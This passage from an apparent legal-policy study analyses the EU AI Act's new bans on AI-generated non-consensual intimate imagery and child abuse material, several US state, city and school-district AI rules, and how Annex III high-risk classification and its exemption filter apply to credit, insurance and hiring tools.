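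The Council added bans on non-consensual intimate material and child sexual abuse material to its position on 13 March. The European Parliament adopted its own position, which included a ban on "nudifier" systems, on 26 March by 569 votes to 45. At that stage, only the Council's text covered child sexual abuse material, according to Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI*. Negotiators agreed on both bans on 7 May.

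The European Parliament gave its final approval on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The vote covered the whole package, so the abstentions do not show that support for the bans had fallen. The Council approved the law on 29 June, and the presidents of both institutions signed it on 8 July. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties would have begun. Finland's concern about timing was therefore reasonable. The bans may not have been the main cause of the delay, though, since La Moncloa describes a strong debate over whether to move the rules for AI in products out of the Act.

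In the recitals, the European Union also links the bans to the package's original aim. It states that, besides protecting women and children, the amendment clarifies the duties of providers and deployers and so addresses "implementation challenges". That wording was probably meant to answer the doubts about adding bans to a law on simplification.

The law set 2 December 2026 as the date from which the bans apply, to give companies time to change their systems.

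### What the new bans cover

The ban on intimate material covers realistic images, video, audio or similar material that depicts an identifiable person's intimate parts or that person in sexually explicit activity. It applies only if the person has not explicitly consented to the making of that material, and consent to the original photograph is not enough.

The ban does not cover cartoons or physically impossible bodies, which do not count as realistic, or nudes of no particular person, which have no identifiable subject. Brightening an existing intimate photograph or changing its background is also allowed, because it exposes nothing new. The recitals also exclude partly nude pictures that do not reveal intimate parts, so a fake picture of a colleague in a bikini would probably be outside the ban, even if she found it humiliating.

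The ban on child sexual abuse material has no consent exception. It also does not require an identifiable child, because it takes its definition from a 2011 directive that covers realistic images of children who do not exist. Its only exception is for conduct that has a "without right" defence in national law, which can protect, for example, police investigators and people who test whether a system complies.

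Both bans apply to providers in two cases. The first is when a provider supplies a system whose intended purpose is to make the prohibited material, so an app that offers to undress people in holiday photos is illegal whatever filters it has.

The second branch deals with systems made for other purposes. A provider breaks the law if all of these are true:

- the system's design, training, capabilities or user features make the material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome;
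- a user can get that outcome without significant technical modification;
- the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that the provider observes or that others report.

Suppose a company sells a general image generator. The company breaks the ban if typing an ordinary sentence regularly turns a photograph of a real person into a nude and nothing in the product stops it. It probably does not break the ban if the generator blocks such requests and one user finds a way around the block after weeks of trying. But once somebody reports the workaround, the company has to take reasonable steps to stop it.

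A service for consenting adults can still be lawful, but under the recitals, it should have a reliable way to collect and prove the consent of the person shown. A checkbox for the uploader to confirm that the person agreed would be unlikely to meet that standard.

Deployers break the bans only if they use a system for the purpose of making the material. This includes bypassing a lawful system's safeguards to make it, but not producing it by accident. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so it doesn't cover a teenager who uses an app at home to make a fake nude image of a classmate. National criminal law may apply to the teenager, but under the AI Act the authorities would have to pursue the company behind the app.

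### Why the ban does not depend on purpose alone

The first drafts were simpler. Stieffatre, in *France and Spain want to amend AI Act*, quotes a proposal to ban systems "intended to generate, modify or reproduce" sexual images that violate a person's dignity, sexual integrity or consent. France proposed adding to the ban any system that generates child sexual abuse material, without mentioning intention.

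A ban based only on intention is easy to apply to a nudifier app, but providers of general products can easily avoid it because they largely define the intended purpose themselves. X could have argued that Grok's image tool was intended for ordinary pictures, and the ban might not have covered the case that prompted it. Makers of nudifier apps could also have relabelled them as photo editors.

The Council's draft recitals, shown beside the agreed text in the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation* (2026), referred to systems "capable of" making the material. Read literally, this would cover almost any powerful image generator, since a determined expert could probably get such an image out of it. The Council avoided this by limiting "capability" to two cases, which closely resemble the two branches of the final test. The final recitals dropped the term and added that the ban should not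 stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate or edit images.

Two other changes may matter more to companies. The Council's draft required "effective" safeguards, while the final law requires "reasonable and adequate" ones, which gives a provider more room to argue that it did enough. The Council had also specified that an outcome could be reproducible even if a user needed particular prompts or repeated attempts, but the final recitals omit that sentence. If a generator produces a prohibited image once in every twenty tries, a court will have to decide whether the result is reproducible. The court should probably find that it is, because a user can make twenty attempts in a few minutes.

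The safeguard branch makes these bans work partly like the high-risk duties, because the provider has to foresee misuse, build in protection and respond to reports. But unlike a high-risk system, an ordinary image generator needs no conformity assessment before it goes on sale, so an authority may not learn that its safeguards are weak until people have been hurt.

### Vague safeguards and open weights

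A provider could fairly object that it faces a fine of up to 7% of turnover under a test that relies on imprecise words such as "reasonable" and "adequate". No filter stops everything, and the law does not specify an acceptable failure rate.

The recitals narrow the uncertainty somewhat. They list possible measures, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and detecting abuse. Measures count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A company can therefore compare its product with its competitors' and keep its test results. This flexible test seems better than a fixed list of filters, which would be clearer but would soon be out of date. A company could also install every filter on such a list and still sell a product that digitally undresses people.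 Regulators and courts must still settle the hardest question, which is how much reduction is sufficient.

A company that wants to prove that its generator cannot make child sexual abuse material may have to try to make some. The recitals mention such testing as a legitimate use, but a defence for it has to exist in national law. *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2026) explains that the underlying rule allows member states to provide a defence for medical, scientific or similar purposes, so a test that is lawful in one country could be a crime in another.

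Providers may also worry about free expression, because the easiest way to comply is to block all nudity, including art and medical illustration, even though the law does not require this. The European Union defends the bans as proportionate because the ban on intimate material covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people who have not consented. This narrow scope is a good answer to the claim that the law itself censors art, but it does less to discourage companies from blocking lawful images, since they lose little by doing so and risk a large fine if they allow an unlawful one.

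The test is harder to apply to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A company that runs its generator on its own website can watch for abuse and quickly repair a filter, but a developer who has published the weights cannot repair the copies on other people's computers. Some open image generators come with a separate filter that a user can switch off by changing a line or two of code.

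Under the law, the steps a provider must take after reports of misuse depend on how it released the system, and the recitals mention open-source releases as an example. A significant technical modification by someone else would protect the original developer. Retraining a model on pornography would probably qualify, but deleting one line of code probably would not. Developers who publish weights therefore have good reason to rely on measures that remain in every copy, such as removing explicit images from the training data. Anyone who retrains the model and distributes it as a nudifier is also a provider, and breaks the ban because of the system's purpose.

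It is less certain whether Article 5 covers weights published alone. The article applies to AI systems, and the Act treats a model as one component of a system, which also needs something like a user interface. The Act's general exemption for open-source systems does not extend to prohibited practices, so Article 5 can clearly apply to a complete open-source image generator. A developer who publishes only a file of weights could argue that it has not supplied a system, and that whoever builds an app around the file is responsible.

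## Bans and permissions for one sector or place

In September 2026, the Los Angeles school district blocked generative AI on its students' laptops and tablets, surprising members of its own board. It moved much faster than the EU, whose first bans began to apply nearly four years after the Commission's draft. The district controls the devices, so it didn't have to define a dangerous system for the whole economy or negotiate with police forces and insurers.

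Most bodies that run a sector have some control over how it operates. For example, a licensing department decides who may practise, and a city council sets rules for its own police. These bodies also know the work, so a school official can tell a reading tutor from a chatbot that writes essays. By contrast, lawmakers drafting an economy-wide list need wording that fits every school, bank and hospital.

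The disadvantage is that this control applies only where the body has authority. A pupil in Los Angeles can still use ChatGPT on a phone at home. Binding the company behind a product requires a law, which can cover one profession, as Illinois's does for therapy, or almost everyone, as Texas's does.

### Therapy in Illinois

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* took effect in August 2025. It bars people and companies from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public in the state, including through AI on the internet, unless a licensed professional conducts it. A company that sells an "AI therapist" there breaks the law even if the product works well.

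Licensed therapists may use AI, but they may not let it:

- make independent therapeutic decisions;
- hold therapeutic conversations with clients;
- produce recommendations or treatment plans without the therapist's review and approval;
- detect emotions or mental states.

The Act defines therapeutic communication broadly enough to include offering reassurance or empathy to someone in distress. A clinic's software may therefore remind a client about an appointment but not comfort her if she replies that she can't cope. The Act's ban on detecting emotions is stricter than EU law, which would generally let a therapist use an emotion recognition system subject to the duties for high-risk systems. The ban also isn't limited to biometric data, so it covers software that looks for signs of depression in typed messages.

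Therapists may still use AI for scheduling, billing, notes and similar support. They need the client's written consent before using AI to help with a recorded or transcribed session. The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy. Its definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians, so the four limits do not appear to apply to psychiatrists.

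In *New Illinois Law Restricts Use of AI in Mental Health Therapy*, Silverboard and Santana (2025) trace the law partly to news stories about chatbots that gave clients inaccurate and sometimes harmful advice. The state's licensing department can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation. In the department's press release (IDFPR, 2025), the state's association of social workers thanked it for advising on the law. The department and the association know far more about therapy than most legislators. But therapists also benefit when a law keeps out a cheap competitor, which is a reason to ask for evidence on what patients gain and lose.

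The law has changed what some companies offer. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that Ash, an app built for therapy, had stopped serving people in Illinois, and that its maker complained that general chatbots remained available. The complaint has some force, because a company that never presents its chatbot as therapy has a better argument that the Act does not apply, even if thousands of people confide in the chatbot. Someone who loses access to Ash may switch to a product with fewer safeguards.

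Utah, by contrast, lets companies offer mental health chatbots under a 2025 law if they disclose what the chatbots are and follow limits on the use of personal information, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A company therefore has to block its app in Illinois but can offer the same app in Utah under these conditions.

### Police face recognition in San Francisco and New Orleans

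San Francisco's 2019 ordinance barred city departments from obtaining or using face recognition, or any information that came from it. The city's supervisors judged that the danger to civil rights outweighed the benefits. The ban covered the police and most other departments, but not shops, residents or federal agencies.

Within months, San Francisco had to amend its ordinance banning city departments from using facial recognition. Many city employees carried iPhones that unlock by recognising the owner's face, so the ordinance arguably banned the city's own phones. In December 2019 the supervisors let departments buy products with facial recognition if they needed the product for something else and had no good alternative.

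Officers could also get around the ban by asking outside agencies to run face searches. The Washington Post reported in May 2024 that San Francisco police had asked for at least five such searches since 2019, none of which produced a match. Police in Austin, Texas, which had passed its own restrictions in 2020, had received results from at least 13 searches by a neighbouring force. These numbers are small for large cities, so the bans probably reduced the use of face recognition, though reporters may not have found every search.

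New Orleans banned police face recognition in December 2020 and loosened the ban in July 2022, as killings rose. The new rule let police request searches when investigating violent crimes and required them to report the results to the council. Politico examined those reports in October 2023 and found 15 completed searches in about ten months. Nine found no match, and three of the other six produced a wrong match.

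The council had loosened the ban because of crime, not because of evidence that the technology worked better than in 2020. Its reporting rule later produced some evidence, but with a large gap. In May 2025 the Washington Post revealed that for two years officers had received live alerts from a private network of face recognition cameras, which the city's rule did not allow. A council that grants its police a narrow exception also has to check whether they stay within it.

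### Texas and the test of intent

Texas wrote a short list of bans for nearly everyone who develops or deploys AI in the state. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the governor signed it in June 2025, and it has applied since 1 January 2026. Under the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, most of the bans depend on what the developer or deployer meant to do. Nobody may develop or deploy AI:

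- in a way that intentionally aims to encourage suicide, self-harm, violence or crime;
- with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group;
- with the sole intent of impairing someone's constitutional rights.

It also forbids developing or distributing AI with the sole intent of making child sexual abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes. Public bodies face further limits on social scoring and on identifying people from biometric data.

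Suppose an employer's hiring software learns from past decisions and rejects women twice as often as men, though nobody intended it to. Under the Texas Act, that difference alone does not prove an intent to discriminate. The women may still have a claim under federal employment law, but the Texas Act would require more evidence of intent, such as an email in which a manager asks for fewer female candidates. The Act's discrimination ban also covers only conduct that state or federal law already forbids, so it mainly adds another enforcer and penalty.

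The words "sole intent" narrow the Act further. The maker of a general image generator with weak safeguards would not breach the Texas ban, because the generator has other purposes, but could breach the EU's new ban.

Unintended harm was one of the concerns that led to the law. The Texas Legislature's analysis of the bill records testimony that unchecked AI "may inadvertently compromise data privacy, perpetuate bias" or make erroneous decisions. An earlier draft by the bill's sponsor, Capriglione, *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, had defined "algorithmic discrimination", a term also used in Colorado's 2024 law, as a condition rather than an aim. The final Act dropped that approach. Its rule requires little paperwork from honest companies but does very little for people harmed by a careless system.

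Enforcement is also lenient. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and only after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem. A company that fixes it and documents the change avoids the lawsuit. Otherwise the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that could have been fixed and $80,000 to $200,000 for one that could not, plus daily penalties for violations that continue. Insurers already subject to laws on unfair discrimination are exempt from the discrimination ban, and federally insured banks satisfy it by following banking law. Companies can settle a complaint by changing their product, so the Act could have an effect even if no lawsuits are filed.

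The Act may affect local bans more than it affects AI companies. It overrides any "ordinance, resolution, rule, or other regulation" on the use of AI adopted by a political subdivision of the state. Read literally, that includes Austin's limits on police face recognition. It may also stop a Texas school district from copying Los Angeles, since school districts are political subdivisions. A court could decide that a city or district may still manage its own staff and equipment, but the text contains no such exception.

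### Generative AI in two school districts

New York City and Los Angeles both announced their limits on 2 September 2026. *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* (New York City Public Schools) sets out the New York policy, and *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (Dale, 2026) describes the one in Los Angeles.

| | New York City | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Students covered by the ban | Nearly 600,000, from classes for two-year-olds to grade 8 | About 378,000, in all grades |
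| What they may not use | Software with student-facing generative AI | Generative AI tools on district devices |
| High school students | Five supervised pilots, with at most 50,000 students, and some career courses | Same ban as younger students |
| What remains allowed | Assistive technology in a disability plan, and necessary tools for English learners | AI on a personal device, unless the student signs in to a district profile |
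| Previous position | Draft guidance that left most uses to teachers | Access from age 13, after a lesson on digital citizenship |

New York also bars companion chatbots in every grade, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). Teachers may plan lessons with AI but may not use it to grade work, monitor behaviour, or decide which students move up a grade. The EU Act classes AI for several of these tasks as high-risk but allows it. A school system can refuse the tools outright because it is the customer.

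Parents drove both decisions. *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes how New York shelved its draft guidance after a backlash from families. At a press conference, Mayor Zohran Mamdani said he had yet to see a study showing that AI benefits younger pupils, apart from research paid for by companies that stand to profit (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026). His point supports caution but does not prove harm, and it puts the burden of proof on the sellers, which Annex III does not do for uses it leaves out.

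The bans are hard to apply. In *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026), Stanford education researcher Victor Lee says that generative AI is hard to separate from the products that contain it. Slide software, translation tools and predictive text may all use it. Los Angeles has told students not to interact with the AI summaries that Google's search page displays by default, but students can hardly avoid reading an answer at the top of the screen.

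New York began switching off AI features in 38 programs. Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026) reports that officials did not at first name the programs, and that many details were still undecided eight days before term. Hidalgo's *NYC's DOE AI Ban?* (2026) later identified the reading tutor Amira and products from the publisher HMH among those that lost features or were withdrawn from classrooms. Los Angeles relies on a commercial web filter, Lightspeed, which blocks whatever it categorises as an AI tool, so a software company's categories determine much of what students can open.

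Both districts have reconsidered bans before. Los Angeles blocked ChatGPT in December 2022 and New York followed in January 2023, but by May 2023 New York's chancellor wanted to embrace it, and by August Los Angeles was considering looser rules. The new limits last for one school year. In New York, a panel of students, parents, teachers and experts is expected to make recommendations in April 2027 and is also supposed to assess the ban's effect. That will be difficult because the ban applied to all the city's younger pupils at once, leaving no comparison group. Test scores from other districts could help, but those districts differ in many other ways.

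### Utah's list of permitted uses

In October 2026, by contrast, Utah let an AI system from the company Nolla Health write first-time prescriptions for acne. The system may diagnose and treat only mild cases, and may prescribe only from a list of approved drugs applied to the skin.

The permission is a contract between the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the state's licensing division and the company, Nolla. The *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts for 12 months from the product's launch and relaxes state licensing rules only for the services in Nolla's proposal. All other law still applies, and Nolla may not use its terms of service to escape liability for medical harm. A competitor with an identical product would need its own agreement.

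*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports three stages of physician review. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out. For patients 101 to 500, a physician reviews each decision afterwards. After that, physicians check a weekly sample.

Those numbers support only modest conclusions about safety. If physicians found no serious errors among 100 patients, the true error rate could be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 500 patients and no serious errors, that upper limit would fall to about 0.6%. That limit may be acceptable for a skin cream, since irritated skin usually heals, but it would be alarming for a drug that can stop the heart.

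The office likewise seems less willing to test a use the more harm a wrong answer could do and the harder that harm is to undo. Every prescribing pilot so far has excluded controlled substances. In an earlier pilot, in which the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, the office removed the heart-rhythm drug flecainide from the list. It also changed the test for reducing review. Doctronic could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total, most of which could have been for a few common drugs, but each group of drugs now needs its own 250.

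A list of permitted uses excludes whatever it doesn't name, so an omission may block something useful, whereas an omission from a list of bans may let through something harmful. If Illinois had not prohibited AI from writing treatment plans, a therapist could have argued that it was allowed. In Utah, Nolla's system can't prescribe an acne cream that the state leaves off its list, so the patient has to see a clinician. New York's high school pilots also use a list of permissions. Students may use five named tools, each with an expected weekly time, and the sellers of other tools have to ask for permission.

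A list of permissions only works where a general prohibition already exists. Utah can decide drug by drug what AI may prescribe because normally only licensed people may prescribe. No such rule covers image generators or film recommendations, so a government that wanted to permit those use by use would first have to ban them all. The method also takes a lot of staff time, because officials have to examine each product and keep monitoring it.

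Expert bodies may disagree about the result. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Division of Professional Licensing refused because a physician was still reviewing every renewal, and it reminded the board that its role was advisory. The board also set up its own AI working group in 2026, which meets regularly with the state's AI office to discuss proposals. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, raises the concern in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human checks become occasional once a pilot advances, which full review in the first stage can't resolve. The concern is strongest where errors are rare and serious, since a weekly sample could easily miss them.

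### When nobody runs the sector

No regulator has authority over the governments that buy autonomous weapons, and the EU Act does not cover military AI, so countries have to agree on rules among themselves. The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) that governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November to start drafting rules, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to produce a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a slower route to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

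A government that bans such weapons alone gives up a weapon its rivals may keep, but a school district loses little if the next district allows chatbots. That makes local rules a reasonable way to start in schools and clinics, even though the rules will vary from place to place. The variation can also be useful, because researchers can compare states that treat the same product differently, but only if somebody collects the results. Utah requires monthly reports from its prescribing companies, while the Illinois Act requires none from therapists or app makers. Utah took the greater risk with patients, but it may learn more about how AI affects them.

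Local rules work less well when people can easily get what is banned from someone the rules don't cover, as San Francisco's police did. They also do little about harm that starts elsewhere. Keeping an undressing app off school laptops does not protect a pupil whose classmate has the app on his own phone.

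## Wording an entry and letting harmless systems out

San Francisco corrected its ordinance within months of finding that it arguably banned the city's own iPhones. Annex III of the EU AI Act binds companies in every member state and takes longer to amend, so lawmakers had more reason to get the wording right the first time. They also added an exemption, in Article 6(3), for systems that match an entry but have little influence on a decision.

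### The five elements of an entry

To find out whether an entry covers its system, a company can ask five questions, which come from Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis (2023), in *To Be High-Risk, or Not To Be*. The ADAPT Centre (2023), their research institute in Ireland, presented the questions as a way to make high-risk systems easier to identify. They concern:

- the domain, or field of use;
- the purpose of the system;
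- its capability, meaning what the technology does;
- the deployer;
- the affected person.

The researchers worked from the draft Act, but Gasiola and colleagues used the same five elements to describe the annex in 2026. Few entries specify all five, as these examples show.

| Element | Credit scoring | Life and health insurance | Emotion recognition | Police lie detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
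| Domain | Essential services | Essential services | Biometrics | Law enforcement |
| Purpose | Judging creditworthiness or setting a credit score | Assessing risk and setting prices | Any lawful purpose | Detecting lies |
| Capability | Any | Any | Inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data | Working as a polygraph or similar tool |
| Deployer | Anyone | Anyone | Anyone | Police, others acting for them, and EU bodies that support them |
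| Affected person | Any human being, but not a company | Any human being, but not a company | Anyone | Anyone |

An entry becomes broader with each element it leaves unspecified. The lie detector entry is narrow partly because it names the deployer. The European Commission gives the example of an accounting firm that uses AI to detect money laundering in order to meet its own legal duties. The law enforcement entries don't cover the firm's system because the firm isn't acting for the police.

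Whether an entry covers a model can depend on what the model is used for. Banks estimate how likely their borrowers are to default in order to calculate how much capital they must hold. The credit entry does not cover a system used only for this. If the bank also uses the system to decide who gets a loan, it is high-risk, even if that is not its main purpose.

What an entry covers also depends on definitions elsewhere in the Act. The infrastructure entry covers only "safety components", and the European Union tightened the definition of that term in July 2026. A system now has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software that only saves electricity at a waterworks has no such function, even if it controls the same pumps as software that monitors for dangerous pressure.

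The Commission's draft guidelines, published on 19 May 2026, are the most detailed guide to the entries, with 451 numbered paragraphs. For many use cases, they give examples of systems that are high-risk, systems outside the entry, and systems inside it that the filter exempts. Article 6(5) had required guidelines by 2 February 2026. The Commission held a first consultation in June and July 2025, according to the policy database Digital Policy Alert, and a second one on the draft until 23 July 2026. It has promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy. No final version appears to have come out by early December, so the Commission may still change its examples.

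### Credit, fraud and insurance

The credit entry covers systems that "evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score", except those that detect financial fraud. Suppose a bank checks loan applications with two programs. One estimates whether the applicant will repay, and the other looks for forged payslips. Only the first is high-risk. Under the draft guidelines, the second stays outside the entry even if the bank uses its result to judge creditworthiness, as long as fraud detection is its main purpose. An honest applicant whose payslip looks forged could therefore be refused a loan because of a system that isn't subject to the high-risk duties.

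The insurance entry has no such exception. If an insurer adds fraud detection to the system that prices its health policies, the whole system remains high-risk. The fraud tool falls outside the entry only if it is a separate system.

The two entries also treat prices differently. The insurance entry covers a system that only sets a health insurance premium, but the credit entry doesn't cover a system that only sets a borrower's interest rate, even if it relies on a credit score from another system. A high price can make either a loan or a policy unaffordable, so the difference is hard to justify by the harm involved.

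Even a phrase that looks precise, such as "life and health insurance", needs interpretation. The European Commission's draft includes accident insurance, private long-term care insurance and personal pensions, but not insurance-based investment products. Including pensions seems a stretch, since lawmakers could easily have named them. The draft also leaves out software that decides whether a health insurer should pay a claim, because such software neither assesses a customer's risk nor sets a price. The entry is too narrow here, since a patient whose insurer wrongly refuses to pay for an operation may suffer far more than one who pays a slightly high premium.

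The heading above an entry can narrow it as well. The credit entry doesn't limit the kind of loan, but it comes under the heading of essential services, so the Commission includes mortgages, ordinary loans and credit card limits, and excludes premium credit cards, travel loans and borrowing to buy securities. A provider that relies on this exclusion must show that its system is only for non-essential services. A system for ordinary personal loans would remain high-risk, even though many people use them to pay for holidays.

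### Lending to a baker

Both entries apply only to "natural persons", the legal term for human beings as opposed to companies. If a baker wants to borrow EUR 20,000 for a new oven, the draft guidelines classify the bank's scoring system according to how she has set up her business and what data the system uses.

| What the system assesses | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|
| The baker as a sole trader, using her personal income and payment history | Yes |
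| The baker as a sole trader, using only business data | No |
| Her company, using its accounts | No |
| The baker herself, because she is backing her company's loan | No |

The European Commission's treatment of sole traders is awkward. It counts them as natural persons even in their commercial activity, but treats a score based only on business data as an assessment of the business. Legally, a sole trader and her business are the same person. If her bakery fails, the bank can usually pursue her savings. Her takings and household bills may also go through the same account, so a provider would have to decide which transactions are business data.

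The exclusion of owners who back a company loan is even more doubtful. The Commission excludes them because the company is the main beneficiary of the credit. But the entry depends on whose creditworthiness the system evaluates, which here is the baker's. She could lose her home if the company fails to repay. The draft also states that a system for company loans is outside the entry only if the provider doesn't intend it to evaluate anyone's personal finances, and a check on the baker would evaluate hers. The final guidelines should remove this contradiction.

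Classification also depends on how the provider plans to sell the system. One listed purpose is enough to make a system high-risk, so a provider that sells a single product for scoring both consumers and companies can't avoid the duties on the ground that the product also scores companies. It could avoid them for a separate product that assesses only companies.

### The four conditions of the filter

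A provider can use the filter if its system's intended task meets at least one of four conditions:

- The task is narrow and procedural. For example, a school's software may sort applications by the year group that each child is applying for.
- The system improves the result of work that a person has already completed, such as by making a written decision clearer.
- The system detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and doesn't replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. It could look for inconsistencies in a teacher's marking.
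- The task only prepares for an assessment. A program may translate a benefits application or find the laws that apply to it.

A program can easily go beyond what each condition allows. Filing visa documents under "identity documents" or "travel itinerary" is a procedural task, but labeling them "useful" or "less useful" is not. A program that improves a finished decision must not propose a substantially different one. A preparatory tool may give an official general information, but not a recommendation on the case.

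The conditions concern the system's task, so a provider can't earn an exemption just by calculating that harm is unlikely. The European Commission says there is no separate risk assessment, which leaves providers less room to skew one in their favor. It also wants authorities to read the conditions narrowly, because they create an exception to rules that protect fundamental rights. The law firm Osborne Clarke, in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), warns that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect.

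A provider cannot avoid high-risk classification by dividing one product into harmless-looking pieces. For example, one module might extract facts from benefit applications, another compare them with the rules, and a third arrange the files by priority. If the modules together materially influence decisions about individuals, the Commission treats them as a single system. The same applies to AI agents that work together on a listed task.

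The draft exempts software that summarises medical reports for an official deciding on healthcare benefits, as long as the official reviews the relevant information in the reports themselves. This exemption looks generous because an official who reads the reports carefully has little need for a summary. The software may therefore lead officials to skip that review, and a summary that omits a diagnosis could then decide the case.

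### Systems that profile people

A system that meets one of the conditions is still high-risk if it profiles people. The Act takes its definition of profiling from EU data protection law. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. Recording applicants' ages isn't necessarily profiling, but using those ages to predict who will stay in a job is. Customs software that looks for risky shipments by route and contents doesn't profile anyone, because it evaluates goods.

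This rule probably keeps more systems in the high-risk category than the narrow reading of the four conditions does. Many Annex III uses involve scoring or predicting something about a person, and the provider of such a system can't avoid the category by arguing that it performs only a procedural task.

Profiling can keep a system high-risk even when it is a secondary function. The European Commission describes a program that checks whether a company's recruiters are departing from its usual hiring decisions. The third condition might exempt that check, but the program also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, so it profiles them and remains high-risk. A similar program that audits past hiring with anonymised data can be exempt.

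### Why a human reviewer is not enough

The Commission says a provider cannot avoid high-risk status by requiring a person to approve every decision, because classification depends on the system's purpose. A tool for ranking job applicants has the same purpose whether or not a recruiter can overrule it.

Human oversight is one of the duties for high-risk systems. If oversight took a system out of the high-risk category, a provider could comply with that one duty and avoid all the others.

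Human review may come too late to affect the decision. The European Commission describes software that checks applicants' backgrounds and labels each person a low, medium or high risk. A caseworker formally reviews the files, but when there are many applicants, the employer may exclude the "high risk" ones before the caseworker opens their files.

A person's involvement can still help show that the system's task is minor. The draft exempts software that transcribes and summarises an interview with a benefits applicant, because the official took part in the interview and can check the summary. A chatbot that gives the official the applicant's age is also exempt, but one that answers legal questions about the applicant's case is high-risk, because its answers materially influence the official's decision.

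### One CV tool in two versions

Suppose a company sells software to a recruiter who has received 300 applications for one job. The basic version extracts the degrees, jobs and dates from each CV and stores them in a searchable database. The advanced version also scores each applicant out of 100 against the job description and puts the five highest scorers at the top.

Both versions match the hiring entry, but the filter can exempt the basic one. The European Commission gives almost the same database as an example of an exempt system, because its function is limited and it doesn't materially affect who gets the job. The software may also sort degrees into standard categories, as long as it doesn't rank the categories.

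The advanced version does not qualify for the exemption, for two reasons. Its ranking influences who gets an interview, so the task is neither procedural nor preparatory. It also profiles applicants by evaluating how well they suit the job. Both reasons would still apply even if the recruiter had to approve every rejection.

The difference between the versions can be very small. The Commission also describes a high-risk tool that searches CV databases and professional websites for candidates who match a recruiter's criteria, such as technical skills and years of experience, and produces a shortlist. Yet a recruiter who searches the exempt database for people with five years of nursing experience also gets a list of matching candidates.

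The most plausible difference is that the database only retrieves facts, while the other tool assesses which profiles fit and selects people for the recruiter. This distinction is hard to draw once the database has a modern search function. If an update lets recruiters type "a reliable senior nurse" and shows the best matches first, the database has probably become high-risk.

Some hiring tools don't need the filter because they are outside the entry. One example is a program that helps an applicant tailor a CV to a job, since the applicant controls it and the employer has no part in it. Another is a program that only checks job adverts for discriminatory wording.

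The distinction affects the paperwork. A provider whose system is outside the entry has no duty to document or register an exemption. The maker of the basic CV tool must do both. Before putting it on the market, the company must record:

- the tool's intended purpose;
- why the tool matches an entry;
- which of the four conditions it meets, and why;
- why it doesn't profile people.

The company must also register the tool in the EU database, in the shorter form that the 2026 amendment allows. The European Union calls this registration crucial for market surveillance and public accountability. If national authorities disagree with the company's assessment, they can order it to meet the high-risk requirements, and they can fine it if it misclassified the tool to avoid those requirements. The Commission encourages employers to look up a product's exemption before they buy it.

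### How often the answer is unclear

In March 2023, while the Act was still under negotiation, the German initiative appliedAI tried to classify 106 AI systems that companies use in areas such as human resources. In *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), it reported that 18% were high-risk, 42% were low-risk and 40% were unclear, so the high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. The unclear cases mostly concerned the entries on critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement.

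Both ends of that range are well above the 10% that Renda and colleagues assumed in their 2021 cost forecast. With the same method, assuming 18% would have raised their upper estimate for the global AI industry from EUR 3.3 billion to about EUR 5.9 billion, and assuming 58% would have raised it to about EUR 19.1 billion.

That comparison shows how much the estimate depends on the share, but it doesn't prove that 10% was wrong. The 106 systems came from appliedAI's library of business uses, which may contain more hiring tools and fewer games or film recommenders than the whole market. The researchers also had only the Commission, Parliament and Council drafts to work from. The final filter and the 2026 draft guidelines should settle some of the cases they found unclear, though the CV database shows that new doubts can appear.

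The appliedAI Institute for Europe's later *Risk Classification Database* (2024) contains 641 systems, including the original 106. After the Act entered into force, the institute classified 628 German AI startups because it was still unclear how German uses of AI were distributed across the risk levels. *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* describes the method, which combined legal expertise with a language model and manual checks.

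The startup study classified only each company's riskiest use. If a startup has one hiring tool and nine harmless products, this method counts the startup as high-risk, although only 10% of its systems are. The study therefore can't directly test the 2021 assumption, which was about systems.

The 2023 study also does not show how reliably people classify AI, because its 40% figure measures how often the rules left the answer open rather than how often two experts would disagree. To measure disagreement, researchers could have several lawyers classify the same product descriptions separately and then compare their answers. A good test would include hard pairs such as the CV database and the shortlisting tool, because nearly everyone can correctly classify an easy case such as a spam filter.

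### Providers as judges of their own products

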